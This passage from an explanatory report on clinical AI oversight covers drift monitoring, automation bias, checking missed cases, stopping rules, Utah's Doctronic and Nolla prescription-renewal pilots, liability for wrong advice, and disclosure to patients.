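A tool can also get worse while its software stays the same. In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI switched off a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic records. COVID-19 had filled the wards with feverish patients, and the alarm began to give false alerts because fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had in the data behind the model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues described the episode in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model was a conventional risk score, much simpler than a language model, but a language model that estimates how likely each disease is could fail in the same way when a new disease appears.

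The hospital noticed the fault because the frequent alarms bothered nurses. If the pandemic had silenced the alarm instead, nurses would have had no such reason to complain. Smaller changes, such as a new clinic that sends older patients or a laboratory that switches its units, can also cause too many or too few alarms. Each week, the hospital can compare the share of cases the tool flags, the share of missing data, and the patients' ages and main complaints with the figures from its shadow deployment. These checks can't establish whether the tool is right, but they take almost no effort and show when someone should investigate.

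Staff habits are harder to monitor, because a fall in clinicians' corrections can mean either a better tool or more automation bias. A hospital can help distinguish the two by adding test cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue, clearly separated from real patients' records, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught eight in ten in January and catch five in ten in June, a fall in corrections over that period suggests growing automation bias. Clinicians may also start writing shorter notes because they expect the tool to fill in the rest, which leaves it with less information to work from.

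### Looking at cases the tool did not flag

A hospital that reviews only the tool's alarms can measure what share of them are correct, but it learns nothing about the cases the tool missed. Many hospitals will be tempted to review only alarms because staff already see them.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. It flags 500 people, including 90 of the 100, and clears the other 9,500. A clinician who reads 500 randomly chosen records from the cleared group has only about a 42% chance of finding even one of the ten missed cases. The random sample is still useful because it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. But the hospital will usually find more missed cases by searching for cleared patients who came back within a month, went into intensive care or received the diagnosis later. That search will miss people who went to another hospital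 or died at home, so for a dangerous disease the hospital should also phone some cleared patients, or check insurance claims and death records.

Doctronic's agreement gives pharmacists one useful check from outside the company, since they can see which renewals came from the AI and send any of them to a physician. The state depends more heavily on the companies for information. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports cover things like the number of patients and "any outcomes they've observed", which can't include what happens to patients after they delete the app.

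### Deciding in advance when to stop

The people who introduced a tool are poorly placed to decide whether to withdraw it, so the hospital should set the conditions for doing so before the tool is used on the first patient. For example, a hospital might pause its tool if reviewers find a second serious error in the first 100 cases. This rule would pause the tool about 81% of the time if the true rate of serious errors were 3%, about 26% of the time if it were 1%, and about 0.5% of the time if it were 0.1%. A hospital that can't tolerate a 1% error rate therefore needs a stricter rule or more cases. A single death to which the tool may have contributed should lead to a pause, even if the tool performs well on average.

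Someone on duty at night also needs the authority to switch the tool off, and staff need another way to do the tool's work. Shutting a tool down can itself harm patients. If Doctronic's service stopped without notice, some patients could run out of medicine before they could see a doctor.

Lack of benefit is another reason to stop. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, about three months into Doctronic's pilot the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either. The state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but it means that review could loosen before anyone knows whether the service helps.

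The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the pilot to stop and complained in a letter of 20 April 2026 that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 physicians signed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, since a patient can otherwise stay on an outdated drug for months or years. News From The States reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still approving every renewal, but said it could change or cancel the programme if the system missed its safety benchmarks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that officials analyse each disagreement between the AI and a physician and score it for risk.

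Full review did protect the first patients, and the risk scores so far ranged from none to minor-to-moderate. But the board also has a point, because its objection is mainly about what happens after that review ends.

The state has since changed the pilot. It removed one drug from the list, clarified the process for others, arranged for outsiders to validate the company's data and had the terms and conditions updated to clarify liability. The slides that list these changes don't give the reason for each. Several checks were running by then, including the case reviews and a test in which outsiders tried to make the system misbehave. That test found potential vulnerabilities. Utah should publish which of these checks exposed the problem with the drug, since that detail would be the most useful to other hospitals and states. The state did involve members of the medical board in planning Nolla's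 pilot.

### Who is liable for wrong advice

In the United States, malpractice law generally asks whether a clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Following a software recommendation is not a complete defence. A doctor who sends home a patient with a sudden headache and a stiff neck because a tool suggested migraine may well be liable, since a careful doctor would have suspected something more serious. If no careful doctor could have spotted the mistake, the patient may have a stronger claim against the tool's maker, or against the hospital for choosing the tool badly or failing to monitor it.

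A clinician who rejects wrong advice has usually prevented harm, but a court can still judge what they did instead. The case is harder when the rejected advice turns out to be right. A clinician who followed accepted practice will normally have a good defence, but the log will show that a warning appeared, and a lawyer will ask why the clinician dismissed it. A short note of the reason helps the clinician answer. Doctors who fear that question could also order scans they consider pointless. As these tools become normal, courts may begin to treat ignoring one as careless.

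There is little case law on medical AI, so lawyers reason from disputes over older software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a family blamed the design of hospital ordering software for a patient's brain damage after surgery. A federal appeals court revived their lawsuit against the software's maker without deciding who was at fault. European law will soon be clearer, because a new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Makers will also be liable for defects in updates they control.

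Utah's pilots treat professional discipline separately from compensation for injured patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company Doctronic. The agreement gives similar protection to physicians whose names appear on renewals for patients they never dealt with. Neither protection stops an injured patient from suing the company. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI, but that helps a patient only if the policy is large enough and the insurer or a court accepts the claim.

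The agreement with Nolla goes further by barring the company's terms of service from excluding its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and the state reviews those terms before launch (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A hospital should check whether its own contracts let the supplier disclaim all responsibility for wrong answers. If they do, the hospital and its doctors will probably have to pay for the harm.

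### What to tell patients

Before Doctronic's AI discusses a prescription renewal, the company must give the patient its name and contact details and explain that the patient is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this before continuing, and can ask for a human physician at any point. Nolla also asks for informed consent.

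Under Doctronic's agreement, a physician approves the 250th patient's renewal in advance but not the 251st's. Patients can't tell from either company's name or the word "AI" how closely anyone will check the answer, and this matters more to them than the software's brand. A hospital using staged review should therefore tell patients which stage it has reached. It should also give the error rate in plain numbers, if it has one, and list the symptoms for which patients should get help whatever the tool advised.

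The law sets a lower minimum. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. A hospital that relies on this exemption should be able to show, from its own checks on reviewers, that clinicians really read the messages.

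A tool that gives a radiologist a second opinion needs less explanation to patients than one that talks to them or makes decisions on its own, and a general notice may be enough. But if the hospital later discovers that the tool gave wrong advice, it should contact the patients concerned, including those who seem unharmed, because some of them may still have the wrong diagnosis.
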